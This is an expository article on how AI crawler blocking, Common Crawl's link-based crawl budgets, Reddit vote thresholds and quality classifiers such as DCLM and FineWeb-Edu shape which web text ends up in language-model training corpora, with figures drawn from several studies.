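Reputable news sites disallow AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a company that grades news outlets. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones disallowed at least one of 63 AI crawlers entirely, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites was 23% in September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced GPTBot.

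For open corpora, the rules for CCBot are the most relevant. In May 2025, 48.3% of the reputable sites disallowed it, compared with 3.1% of the misinformation sites. CCBot could therefore fetch 52% of the reputable sites and 97% of the misinformation sites, which gives misinformation sites a selection ratio of about 1.9 relative to reputable ones, counting each site once. Popularity doesn't seem to explain the gap. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues examined the 14 working misinformation sites among the web's 10,000 most visited, and ten placed no restrictions on AI crawlers.

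Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found the same pattern among 3,668 news outlets.

| Outlets | Share that disallowed GPTBot |
| --- | --- |
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |

Because both studies rely on Media Bias/Fact Check, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used separate sources. But Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also sorted about 15,000 sites by the voter registration of the Twitter users who had shared them. Of the sites that Democrats and Republicans shared in similar proportions, 18.5% disallowed GPTBot, compared with about 7% of those shared mostly by one party, whichever party it was.

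Robots.txt doesn't show every block, though. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues also sent requests under the names of two Anthropic crawlers to see which servers refused them. ClaudeBot was refused by 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites. Almost none of the misinformation sites that refused both crawlers disallowed them in robots.txt. Perhaps their hosting companies block such requests without the owners having thought about it. For ClaudeBot at least, the real gap between the groups must be smaller than the gap in their published rules. The researchers didn't test CCBot this way.

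The difference may come from money more than principle, since newspapers sell subscriptions, while a site that wants to spread its message gains from being copied. Several publishers that block AI crawlers, including the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde*, make an exception for OpenAI, with which they have licensing agreements. OpenAI can therefore train on reputable news that is missing from recent Common Crawl snapshots, so open corpora should lose more of this news to blocking than OpenAI's own data does.

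The finished data seem to have shifted toward politically one-sided sites, as expected. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that these sites' share of tokens rose from 27.7% to 31.0% between the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, an open English corpus that Hugging Face filtered from Common Crawl. The odds of a token coming from a one-sided site therefore rose by a factor of 1.17. Closures alone would have raised those odds by a factor of 1.14 if 18.5% of balanced sites and 7% of one-sided sites had closed to CCBot.

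This close match may be a coincidence. Sites differ hugely in size, the web itself changed in those five years, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't claim that blocking caused the shift. The direction of the shift is also more believable than its size, because their paper's discussion gives much larger increases (54.6% for one-sided left-leaning sites and 43.5% for right-leaning ones) that don't fit the figures in its results.

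The loss of reputable news is also small in absolute terms. Outlets with high factual ratings supplied 0.46% of FineWeb's tokens in 2020 and 0.26% in 2025. A model might know less about recent events as a result, but a drop of 0.2 percentage points can't change the average tone of a corpus much. One-sided sites aren't necessarily angrier than balanced ones. The word pairs that distinguish them, such as "climate" and "change" on the left and "Jesus" and "God" on the right, mostly reflect different subjects.

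Blocking has had less effect on educational text so far. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that a classifier rates as educational. They found that more than 20% of its tokens collected before 2024 came from pages that sites had closed to CCBot by August 2025. Yet the share of FineWeb text that qualified for FineWeb-Edu rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since then. Builders can keep using the older pages because a new robots.txt rule doesn't remove them from snapshots that Common Crawl has already published.

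## How links and crawl budgets decide which pages are fetched

Common Crawl fetches only some of the pages that are online and open to it. Its August 2026 snapshot has pages from 40.2 million hosts. A host is the part of a web address that names one site, such as en.wikipedia.org. The link graph described in Common Crawl's *Host- and Domain-Level Web Graphs May, June, and July 2026* (2026) lists 240.4 million hosts, six times as many. Some of those returned only error pages, and others are listed only because a fetched page links to them. The gap is even larger for single pages. Baack (2024), in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, quotes Common Crawl's main crawl engineer, who calls the share of the web's addresses in the collection "very, very small".

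### The monthly fetch list

Common Crawl's crawler works from a private database of known addresses. Sebastian Nagel, a Common Crawl engineer, explained how this works on the project's mailing list, in reply to Thrush (2022), *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*. New addresses come from the previous crawl, a small side crawl just before the main one, and sitemaps, which are files where a site lists its own pages. The software picks among them partly at random and partly by rank. An address drops out if the crawler hasn't come across it for 13 months.

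For each monthly crawl, the software scores every address in the database. It starts with a base score for the page and adds a little for each day since the last fetch, or more if the crawler has never fetched the page. It subtracts a little for each day since the address last turned up, and a further amount if the last fetch returned an error or an unchanged page. Suppose each day since the last fetch adds 0.01. A page with a base score of 0.3 that was last fetched 100 days ago then scores 1.3, ahead of a page with a base score of 0.9 fetched 30 days ago, which scores 1.2. A few pages have base scores high enough to get into almost every crawl, while the crawler rotates through the rest.

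The software discards addresses that score below a threshold and takes the rest in order of score until each host and each domain reaches its limit. (A domain, such as wikipedia.org, can contain many hosts.) A similar limit applies to the number of addresses that enter the database from each site, because the crawler could never fetch every page of a very large site. Nagel told Stegrell (*Mixture of questions*, 2023) that a domain's rank by a measure called harmonic centrality determines how many of its addresses the software samples. The crawler samples links from sitemaps only for "important" domains, according to a message in the mailing-list thread *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?*

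The rules have since become more complex. Common Crawl (2026) explains that the crawler estimates how fast each page changes and returns less often to pages that rarely do, which leaves more room for new ones. None of the published rules uses likes, votes or views. Common Crawl aims for frequent snapshots of "popular pages", but it ranks popularity by links, so readers' attention can affect the crawl only if it produces links.

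### Harmonic centrality

Harmonic centrality scores a host by how few links separate it from the rest of the web:

H(x) = sum of 1 / d(y, x) over every other host y

Here d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from host y to host x. A host one link away adds 1 to the score, a host two links away adds 1/2, and a host with no route to x adds nothing.

In an invented web of four hosts, a forum and a shop link to a newspaper, and a blog links to the forum. The forum and the shop are one link away from the newspaper and the blog is two links away, so the newspaper scores 1 + 1 + 1/2 = 2.5. The forum scores 1 because only the blog can reach it, in one link. The blog and the shop score 0 because no host links to them. The table shows what happens if either the newspaper or the shop adds a link to the blog.

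| Host | At first | Newspaper links to blog | Shop links to blog instead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newspaper | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Forum | 1 | 1.83 | 1.5 |
| Blog | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Shop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The newspaper's link helps the blog twice as much as the shop's link does, because the forum and the shop can now reach the blog through the newspaper. The forum gains too, although nobody added a link to it, because the blog already links to it.

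A single link from a hub can give a site most of its score. Suppose that 36 million hosts can each reach a hub in three links, which gives the hub a score of 12 million. A new site that the hub links to is four links from all of those hosts and immediately scores 9 million. A link from a second, similar hub would add very little, because the distances would hardly shrink.

*How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data* (Burns, 2026), a Common Crawl blog post for search marketers, reverses the definition above and describes the score as how easily a domain can reach others. By that description, a site could raise its own score by linking to many others. But the post also advises that one link from the core of the web can be worth more than dozens from isolated sites, which fits the inward definition. *Common Crawl's First In-House Web Graph* (Nagel, 2017), which introduced the ranking,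 lists as one advantage that spam influences it less.

Two features of the link graph weaken its connection with readers' interest. The graph records only whether one host links to another, not how often, so a newspaper whose stories spread through ten thousand threads on one forum gains only one link from it. The graph also counts links that nobody clicks. According to Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics*, it includes links to images, scripts and web fonts, so the host of a company that supplies fonts to a million sites can be very central even if nobody reads it. Burns names Facebook, Google, YouTube and Wikipedia as the highest-ranked domains. People use all four heavily, but share buttons and embedded videos on other sites probably account for part of their rank.

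### From attention to links

A widely read post can gain links most directly when readers paste its address into comments and forum threads. Many sites put a "nofollow" tag on links that users post, a request that search engines not treat the link as a recommendation. Sites adopted the tag to make comment spam less profitable. If a crawler ignores tagged links, even thousands of such comments help a page only if some of those readers also link to it from their own sites.

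Journalists may also quote the post and link to it. If the post is on X, the link adds nothing to the platform's centrality, because most newspapers already link to X. The crawler can find the post's address in the article, but it can't fetch the post if the platform blocks crawlers. If the post is on the writer's own blog, the same link could substantially raise the centrality of a little-known host, as in the four-host example. The crawler would then fetch more of the blog's pages, including ones that nobody shared. A link counts equally whether the journalist admires the post or condemns it, so outraged writing could raise its host's centrality through links from critics.

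Search engines could add a feedback loop. Pages near the top of the results get more visitors, some visitors write pages that link to what they found, and the extra links may push the original pages higher. Salganik, Dodds and Watts saw the same kind of loop with downloads in their music market. According to figures Burns reports from a marketer, Brie Moreau, AI products cite the first Google result for a query about 46–48% of the time, and the tenth about 19–20%. These figures don't measure which pages gain links or enter a crawl, so they aren't evidence for the loop.

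All three routes are plausible, but there are few measurements of them. An article in Search Engine Journal describes one case. A site owner could tell that Common Crawl's crawler had found one of the site's pages through a link in a newsletter, because the stored address still contained the newsletter's tracking codes. Attention to the page had produced a link that led the crawler to fetch it. But the page was in only one of the last twelve crawls, and the July crawl had captured 42 of the 97 pages in the site's sitemap.

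To measure the effect properly, a researcher would need posts with known view counts, a count of the hosts that later linked to each post, and a record of which posts the crawler fetched. Good posts may get both more views and more links, so the researcher would also need something like Moehring's comparison of near-ties on Reddit.

### Does centrality find good pages?

Researchers know much more about the later step, from links to the pages that the crawler collects. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026), a study from inside the Common Crawl Foundation, tested Common Crawl's approach. The main sample has 3.01 million documents from 532,628 hosts in the early 2024 snapshot. Ten classifiers of the kind corpus builders use as filters scored each document. Six predict how useful a page is for training, and the other four detect content about science, education,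 technology or medicine. "Quality" in this study means a high score from such a classifier.

Ostendorff first asked how much a page's score depends on its host. The answer is a share of variance:

host share = variance between hosts / (variance between hosts + variance within hosts)

The share of variation in quality that lies between hosts is 1 if pages on the same host always have the same score, and 0 if knowing the host doesn't help predict a page's score. For the ten classifiers it was between 0.43 and 0.62, so a crawler can act on about half of the variation by choosing hosts well. The rest is between pages on the same host.

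Next, Ostendorff simulated crawlers that could fetch only 10% of the pages and took hosts in different orders. A crawler that started with the most central hosts collected between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-quality pages as one that took hosts in random order, depending on the classifier. An ideal crawler, given each host's quality in advance, collected 4 to 8 times as many. Putting central hosts first also reduced variety, as the selected hosts covered 223 top-level domains, such as .org or .de, compared with 422 in random order.

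Centrality did worst with DCLM, a widely used quality classifier, where it performed worse than chance. Language explains part of this. DCLM learned from English examples but gives hosts in other languages far higher scores, with a median of 0.29 compared with 0.0005 for English hosts. Its scores have a correlation of −0.08 with centrality across all hosts and +0.06 among English hosts alone. For FineWeb-Edu, a classifier of educational value, the correlation among English hosts is +0.24. Central English hosts therefore tend to score slightly better, but the tendency is too weak to guide a crawler well.

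In *CRAW4LLM*, Yu, Liu and Xiong (2025) trained language models on pages collected by simulated crawlers. They used a commercial search engine's index of 900 million English pages and the links between them. Each crawler started from 10,000 random pages and followed links until it had collected 20 million. One always took the page with the most incoming links, one chose at random, and one took the page with the highest DCLM score. They trained a 411-million-parameter model on each collection, tested it on 23 tasks, and compared the results with those of an ideal model trained on pages from the top 10% of the whole index. In a second round, the first two crawlers collected 40 million pages and kept the best 20 million.

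| Page the crawler takes next | Performance, relative to the ideal | After collecting twice as many and keeping the best half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most incoming links | 69.5% | 83.3% |
| Random | 78.1% | 87.7% |
| Highest quality score | 95.3% | – |

Crawling the pages with the most incoming links first produced a worse model than following links at random. Ostendorff's point about language can't explain this, because all the pages were in English. Perhaps many of the most-linked pages are home pages, login forms and privacy notices, which contain little worth learning from. Incoming links are also a rough stand-in for harmonic centrality. The best crawler had an advantage because the classifier that guided it also defined the ideal. Yu and colleagues left out practical limits, such as how fast a crawler may send requests to one server.

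The quality-led crawler did well partly because high-scoring pages tend to link to other high-scoring pages. If pages also tend to link to others with a similar tone, a crawler that starts from angry pages will find more angry pages. This is less of a concern for Common Crawl, which has a broad database, than for a small crawl with a few starting points.

### Where the crawl falls short

Ostendorff also checked the budgets that Common Crawl actually used. For 5.7 million hosts in the early 2024 snapshot, the study compared coverage (the share of a host's known addresses that the crawler fetched) with the share of fetched pages that passed a strict quality filter. The correlation was −0.08, and it ranged from −0.06 to −0.15 in five other snapshots from 2021 to 2024. The median share of pages that passed the filter was 20% for hosts with the lowest coverage and 4% for hosts with nearly complete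 coverage.

The crawler left an estimated 58 million high-quality pages behind in that snapshot. This assumes that the unfetched pages on each host are as good as the fetched ones, which nobody has checked by fetching them. 6.5% of the hosts hold 62% of the pages left behind. Hosts with .uk addresses hold 23% of them but make up 6.1% of the hosts. Most of the hosts are hard to classify, but among those Ostendorff could label, news publishers and scholarly archives are the most common. Small crawl budgets may therefore add to the loss of edited news that robots.txt rules cause.

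In another simulation, the crawler fetched three pages from each host, scored them, and used the rest of its crawl budget on the hosts with the best samples. At small budgets, this found up to 7.8 times as many good pages per fetch as dividing the budget equally among hosts. Fetching more pages from central hosts was hardly better than the equal division. Ostendorff notes that favoring hosts with high-scoring samples might neglect languages and kinds of writing that the classifiers underrate. Common Crawl also set out to sample the web for many purposes, not to supply model builders.

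None of the ten classifiers measures anger, certainty or performance, so the study gives no selection ratio for those traits. A researcher could get one from the same data by running an outrage classifier on a few pages from each host and correlating the results with coverage. Outrage plausibly clusters by host too. If it does, crawl budgets could change its share in a snapshot even if the crawler treated all the pages on a host alike.

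### Domains that are always in the crawl

Some sites appear in every Common Crawl snapshot, while others appear in only some. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026) estimated how many belong to each group in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*. They treat the web as an urn of domains, from which Common Crawl draws a fraction c in each crawl. Between crawls, a fraction α of the domains survives, and new ones replace the rest.

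This gives a formula for containment, the share of one crawl's domains that reappear in another crawl Δt rounds later. To reappear, a domain must survive every round in between, with probability α each time, and the later crawl must then draw it, with probability c:

containment = c × α^Δt

If c is 0.78 and α is, say, 0.95, containment after 12 crawls is 0.78 × 0.54, or 42%. After 60 crawls it is under 4%.

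The researchers fitted the model to 51 Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2025 in two ways. One used containment, and the other used the growing count of distinct domains over successive crawls. If all domains behaved alike, both methods would give the same c and α, but they didn't. Paris and colleagues then added a core, a fraction κ of the urn that never disappears and is in every crawl. The formula becomes

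containment = κ + (1 − κ) × c × α^Δt

where c and α now describe only the domains outside the core. Both methods then gave a core of about 0.4. With that core and the same invented α, containment after 60 crawls would be 42% instead of under 4%.

The core makes up a larger share of any one snapshot than of the urn. If the urn holds 1,000 domains, 400 of them (40%) belong to the core, and all 400 are in the snapshot. The crawler draws 78% of the other 600, or 468, so the core makes up 400 of the snapshot's 868 domains, or 46%. A core domain is 1/0.78 = 1.28 times as likely to be in a given snapshot as another domain.

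These numbers may be slightly too high. Containment is a share of the domains in a crawl, so the constant term in the formula should be the core's share of a crawl rather than of the urn. If 0.4 is the share of a crawl, the core is about 34% of the urn. The model is also a simplification, because no domain lasts forever. Even with the core added, the two methods still give somewhat different values of c, which suggests that the domains outside the core also differ from one another.

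Common Crawl can cover 78% of domains and still hold a very small share of the web, as the engineer said. The 78% is a share of only the domains eligible under Common Crawl's own rules, and a domain counts as covered if the crawler fetches any of its pages. A newspaper in the core has at least one page in every snapshot, but a particular column may never be fetched.

The model doesn't show what happens to single posts on Common Crawl's core domains. Paris and colleagues also fitted it to single addresses in a different collection, the German Academic Web, which revisited university sites about twice a year. The core was only about 6% of those addresses. The others had a 62% chance of surviving to the next crawl, which implies an average of 0.62/0.38 = 1.6 further crawls, or roughly ten months. The two collections differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but a stable set of sites can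 clearly contain pages that change quickly.

### Training on central and peripheral hosts

Corpus builders can also use centrality to choose among pages they have already crawled. Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026) tried this with Common Crawl's link graph in *Hubs or Fringes*. Their best results came from betweenness centrality, which measures how often a host lies on the shortest route between two others. In the four-host web, once the newspaper links to the blog, the newspaper lies on three such routes, the blog on two, the forum on one and the shop on none.

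Facebook, Google and YouTube head the list of bridging hosts, followed by LinkedIn and the English Wikipedia. Hosts such as a small dance-film company and a personal writing blog are at the other end. If people's attention shaped the corpus through centrality, builders who favour central hosts should get more text from social platforms, provided the crawler could fetch it.

The researchers trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from different mixes and tested them on 23 tasks.

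| Training data | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Uniform sample of all hosts | 39.8% |
| Half from the most central hosts, half from the least central | 41.4% |
| Pages with the best quality scores | 42.3% |
| Centrality and quality scores combined | 43.8% |

Sampling only from the most central hosts did worse than uniform sampling in four of the five task groups, and better only in symbolic reasoning. The least central hosts helped most with factual knowledge. Badoni and colleagues conclude that models learn different things from the most and least central hosts.

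The evidence for the mix is weak. For models with about 400 million parameters, the best mix beat uniform sampling by only 0.1 points, and the 41.4% comes from the best of several mixes the researchers tried. The larger models may be better able to use varied text, as the paper suggests, or part of their gain may be luck. The tasks measured knowledge, comprehension and reasoning rather than tone, so the results don't show whether text from central hosts makes a model sound angrier or more certain.

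### Popular sites and popular posts

A domain's rank by centrality can differ widely from its rank by number of pages in a crawl. Common Crawl publishes a table of the domains with the most pages in its December 2025 snapshot, which contains about 2.17 billion pages.

| Domain | Pages in the snapshot | Share of all pages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blogspot | 19.4 million | 0.89% |
| Wikipedia | 4.3 million | 0.20% |
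| Fandom (fan-written wikis) | 1.4 million | 0.07% |
| YouTube | 274,000 | 0.013% |
| Substack | 266,000 | 0.012% |
| Facebook, Reddit, X | fewer than 94,000 each | under 0.005% each |

A blogging service that was most popular in the 2000s has at least 200 times as many pages in the Common Crawl snapshot as Facebook, one of the most central domains on the web. Common Crawl warns that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented because its crawler obeys robots.txt and tries not to overload servers.

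Crawl budgets also make each page on a very large site less likely to be fetched. Suppose a forum has ten million pages and a limit of 100,000, while an obscure blog has 50 pages and a limit of 100. A forum page has on average a 1% chance of being in the snapshot, while the crawler can fetch the whole blog. A given post is therefore more likely to be included if it is on the blog, even though the forum has far more readers and supplies far more pages in total.

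A forum's most popular posts should be more likely to be fetched than its ignored ones if other sites link to them more often, but the size of the advantage is unknown. A participant in the mailing-list thread about how much of the web Common Crawl contains proposed testing this directly by comparing the popularity of YouTube videos with what is in the crawl. YouTube displays view counts, and the December snapshot has more than a quarter of a million YouTube pages, so a researcher could compare the view counts of the videos among them with those of a random sample of all YouTube videos.

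On current evidence, a site's popularity predicts fairly well whether Common Crawl has discovered it, as long as other sites link to it. Popularity is a much weaker predictor of how many of the site's pages are fetched, because access rules and crawl limits also affect that number. A large audience may make a single post more likely to be fetched, but nobody has shown by how much, or whether outraged posts benefit more than calm ones.

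## Upvotes, quality classifiers and deduplication as filters

Common Crawl's published rules don't use votes, but several teams have used votes to filter text after it was collected. Some set a minimum vote score for Reddit posts or comments. Others trained a classifier on popular text and used it to score pages that nobody had voted on, so votes influenced the selection of much more text.

### Links that Reddit users liked

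OpenAI built WebText, the corpus for its 2019 model GPT-2, from web pages linked on Reddit. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) reports that a page outside Wikipedia qualified if a post with at least 3 karma linked to it. Reddit users voted on the post, so some may have read only its title.

OpenAI didn't release WebText, so researchers study an open replica called OpenWebText. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) found that 1% of its 311,000 domains supplied 75% of its documents. The BBC and the *Guardian* supplied the most, with 1.5% each, followed by the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and Reuters. The links tended to come from busy subreddits such as r/politics and r/worldnews.

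Gururangan and colleagues warn that viral media tend to provoke awe, anger or anxiety, but a post can reach a score of 3 without going viral. That threshold excludes posts that readers ignored or disliked. The resulting text was mostly mainstream news, probably in a formal style.

For GPT-3, released in 2020, OpenAI needed far more text than Reddit's links could supply. It filtered Common Crawl with a classifier trained to tell WebText, Wikipedia and books from ordinary Common Crawl pages. The Pile, an open corpus, also used a classifier to drop pages that didn't resemble WebText.

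Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter from OpenAI's description to find out whose writing it favoured. They used equal amounts of OpenWebText, Wikipedia and books as examples of good text, so a third of the examples came from pages that Reddit users had upvoted. They scored 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Articles from larger schools, and from schools in wealthier, better educated and more urban areas, tended to get higher scores.

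The researchers also compared 10,000 of the opinion pieces by topic and style. A piece entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher, on average, than one about food, and a sports piece scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered a piece's score by 5 points, while doubling its length raised it by 9, so a long personal anecdote could still score higher than a short impersonal report.

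If political writing is angrier than writing about food, such a filter would raise the share of outrage through its choice of topics alone. Voters on r/politics may have contributed to this, but the study can't separate their influence from that of Wikipedia and books. The filter scored texts by how closely they resembled the examples, and its scores did not track factuality ratings of news sources, standardised test scores or literary awards.

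### Three votes and 500 characters

WebText and GPT-3's filter are now history, but later corpora use versions of both methods. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*, describe an open English corpus of three trillion tokens, about 3% of them from Reddit. The Reddit text came from Pushshift's archive and covers December 2005 to March 2023. The builders removed

- comments with a vote score below 3;
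- comments shorter than 500 characters and opening posts shorter than 400;
- anything longer than 40,000 characters;
- anything that its author had deleted or marked as "over 18", or that moderators had removed;
- everything from 26,123 subreddits that were banned or contained a lot of adult material.

Two findings from earlier research are given as reasons for the vote threshold. Comments deep in a thread tend to have low scores, and so does content that is more likely to lead to emotionally charged discussion. If the second finding holds, the threshold has a selection ratio below 1 for outrage, the opposite of what one might expect from a filter based on popularity.

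The argument is plausible for anger that divides a community. Suppose 200 people read an angry comment. If 10% upvote it and 10% downvote it, its score is about zero and the threshold removes it. If 10% upvote it and only 1% downvote it, it scores about 18 and stays. The threshold therefore filters out divisive comments rather than angry ones, and a furious comment that the whole subreddit agrees with passes easily. It also favours comments with many readers, as raw vote scores generally do.

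The evidence for less outrage comes from the earlier research, not from measuring Dolma's own comments. A researcher could estimate the ratio by running an outrage classifier on comments in Pushshift's archive just above and just below the threshold, comparing those from the same subreddit and at the same depth in the thread.

The length rule may affect tone more than votes do. Five hundred characters is roughly 90 words, so the rule removes one-line insults, slogans and jokes however many votes they have, but keeps long rants and long staged anecdotes. Soldaini and colleagues also made each comment a separate document, because models trained that way did better in their tests than those trained on whole threads. A model can therefore learn from an angry reply without seeing what provoked it.

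Dolma also filtered hostile language directly, using classifiers trained on comments that people had labelled toxic. On web pages, a strict setting removed 29–35% of the text and a permissive one 6–7%. The strict setting gave better test results, but Dolma used the permissive one to keep enough tokens. For code, it filtered by another kind of vote, removing projects with few or no stars on GitHub, the site where programmers publish them.

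### A classifier trained on top answers

A vote threshold affects only text that people voted on, but Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, used votes to help filter a large part of Common Crawl. Their project, DCLM, compares ways of building a corpus by training the same models on the resulting corpora. They trained its quality classifier on 400,000 documents, half good examples and half random web pages.

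Half of the 200,000 good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of mostly machine-written instructions and answers. The rest came from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a subreddit where people ask for simple explanations. Each ELI5 example pairs a question with its top-scoring answer, or the longest one if several tied. The question needed a vote score of at least 0 and at least three comments, and the answer needed a score of at least 5.

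The classifier is a fastText model, a simple program that can score billions of pages cheaply. During training, it in effect learns one number for each word and each pair of neighbouring words. The number is positive if the word or pair is more typical of the good examples, and negative if it is more typical of random web pages. To score a new page, the program averages the numbers for everything on the page and converts the average into a probability:

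score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + average))

where b is a constant that it also learns. With b set to 0 and invented averages, a blog post that explains the tides might average 1.2 and score 0.77, a political rant 0.4 and 0.60, and a shop page −2 and 0.12. Li and colleagues then kept the top 10% of pages. If the cut-off fell at 0.7, only the blog post would survive. Nobody on Reddit needs to have seen it, because it passes by sharing words with answers that Reddit users liked.

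*MoganBert-TR* (2026), a paper on training a Turkish language model, describes a fastText model trained to copy a slower classifier's decisions about which documents to keep. After training on about 480,000 of these decisions, the fastText model agreed with the slower classifier on 94.4% of decisions in a batch that neither had processed before. It handled 8,880 documents a second, about 90 times as many as the slower classifier.

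But DCLM's classifier reflects voters' preferences less than this suggests. Votes determined which answer Li and colleagues took from each ELI5 thread, but they trained the classifier to distinguish those answers from random web pages, not from lower-voted answers. Most differences between an ELI5 answer and a shop page would exist even if people had voted at random. The votes can affect the classifier only through features that distinguish top answers from other answers.

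Certainty might be one of these features. People who ask for a simple explanation usually can't check it, so a clear, confident answer may get more upvotes than a more accurate one full of qualifications. Words such as "perhaps" would then be rarer in the good examples and get lower numbers. But even confident ELI5 answers may contain more hedges than shop pages and advertisements do, which would raise the numbers. Li and colleagues released their models, so someone could compare the classifier's numbers for hedges and boosters, then retrain it on low-scoring answers to see how much the votes affect those numbers.

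### Do votes mark quality?

Li and colleagues compared classifiers trained on several different sets of good examples. For each classifier, they trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on the pages it selected and measured the model's average accuracy on 22 tasks, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100.

| Good examples for the classifier | Model's score |
| --- | --- |
| OpenHermes and top ELI5 answers | 41.0 |
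| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books, as for GPT-3 | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 |

OpenWebText2, a later replica of WebText, reflects the links Reddit users favored, and it performed worst of the four example sets. The best set included ELI5 answers, but half of it came from outside Reddit, and all of it consisted of instructions or questions with answers. The comparison shows that explanations make good examples. It didn't include a classifier trained on low-scoring ELI5 answers, so it doesn't show whether votes pick out the good explanations.

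Quality here means how much a text improves a model's test scores, which is different from what people judge when they read a page. Li and colleagues asked 16 students and professors in AI to rate 499 documents as good or bad training text. The filter that agreed with them most closely was a language model that answered questions about each page. Training on the text it selected produced a worse model than training on text selected by several fastText filters that agreed with the raters less.

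DCLM's classifier is still in use. *Olmo 3* describes a new version from late 2025, again trained with OpenHermes and ELI5 among the good examples. Its builders added two large collections of chatbot conversations, which probably reduces Reddit's influence. They ranked pages by score within each of 24 topics to decide which would get extra copies. Political pages are therefore ranked only against each other, so the classifier can't favour politics as a subject the way GPT-3's filter did. Within politics, it could still favour calm explanations over rants.

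In *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), Ma, Huang and colleagues described the original DCLM classifier as widely used for filtering Common Crawl. They found that it removes too many programming pages, which makes the resulting models worse at code. An angry column or a list of software commands can score badly just because it doesn't look like an answer to a question.

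### Upvotes as preference data

Votes are used more directly when a model has to learn which of two answers people preferred. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic trained preference models, which score texts by how much people would like them. Developers use these scores to adjust a language model's behaviour after pretraining. Because careful human judgments are expensive, the researchers first trained their preference models on millions of public judgments.

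For Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, they gave each answer a score:

score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number

An answer with 7 upvotes scored 3, one with 100 scored 7, and one with 1,000 scored 10. The researchers added 1 if the asker had accepted the answer, and gave answers with negative votes a score of −1. They then paired answers to the same question that had different scores, which gave 5.8 million training pairs.

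The logarithm and rounding mainly discard near-ties. For example, answers with 7 and 10 upvotes both score 3, so they can't form a pair unless the asker accepted one of them. Within a pair, only the order of the two answers counts, so a lead of 990 upvotes has no more effect on the model than a lead of 5.

The 1.1 million pairs from Reddit had no such protection. The researchers took two comments from the same point in a thread and labelled the one with more upvotes as better, even if the count was 2 to 1. Many of these pairs must reflect which comment came first or stood higher on the page, since position strongly affects reactions on Reddit. The researchers limited the data to about fifty subreddits they considered good, including ELI5 and AskHistorians, where moderators and readers expect careful answers. They also used 1.4 million pairs from Wikipedia, made from edits that undid suspected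 vandalism.

This extra training on the public data helped models with more than about a billion parameters when the researchers later had only 500 pairs for a new task. Accuracy on the new tasks was about 5 points higher when the researchers replaced each ranked pair with separate labels of "good" for one text and "bad" for the other. They suspect that a model trained on detailed rankings has to unlearn them when a new task ranks texts differently.

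In another test, they replaced each lower-voted Reddit comment with a machine-written one. The resulting preference models did better on two kinds of task, perhaps because both also contained machine-written text. Upvotes evidently carry some information about what people want, but a higher vote score on Reddit doesn't reliably mean a better answer elsewhere.

### Educational value instead of votes

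FineWeb-Edu shows that a quality classifier doesn't need votes. Penedo and colleagues asked a language model, Llama 3, to rate 460,000 random web pages for educational value from 0 to 5. They instructed it to focus on primary and middle school knowledge so that it wouldn't favor technical papers. They then trained a smaller model on 410,000 of the pages to predict these ratings, and used it to score all of FineWeb. Pages with a rounded score of 3 or more went into FineWeb-Edu, which has 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens.

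On a test of school science, models trained on FineWeb-Edu answered 57% of questions correctly, compared with 46% for models trained on FineWeb. Popularity could affect the Llama 3 ratings used to build FineWeb-Edu only indirectly, for example if Llama 3 had learned from popular text what a good explanation looks like.

The classifier still responds to style as well as content. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and 6–7% of the pages went from failing to passing. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas examined. Part of the problem lies in the original ratings. On 100 pages that the researchers picked mainly because rewriting had changed their scores a lot, human raters gave scores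 0.77 points lower than the language model did.

This probably works against outrage and performative writing, because an angry post or a staged anecdote looks nothing like an encyclopedia article. It may also favour certainty, since Wikipedia and textbooks state most things firmly. A false claim in that style could score better than a true one in a chatty, hesitant forum post. However, nobody counted hedges in this study, and a careful rewrite might have kept them.

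Simpler filters can also affect performative text. Penedo and colleagues removed documents in which at least 67% of the lines had fewer than 30 characters. The rule is meant to remove menus and lists, but it would also remove a post that puts every five-word sentence on its own line, while keeping similar posts with slightly longer sentences.

### Copies of viral text

Popularity can also affect a corpus without any votes, because people copy popular text. A story that appears on 50 sites has up to 50 times the weight of one that appears on a single site, unless the corpus builders remove the copies.

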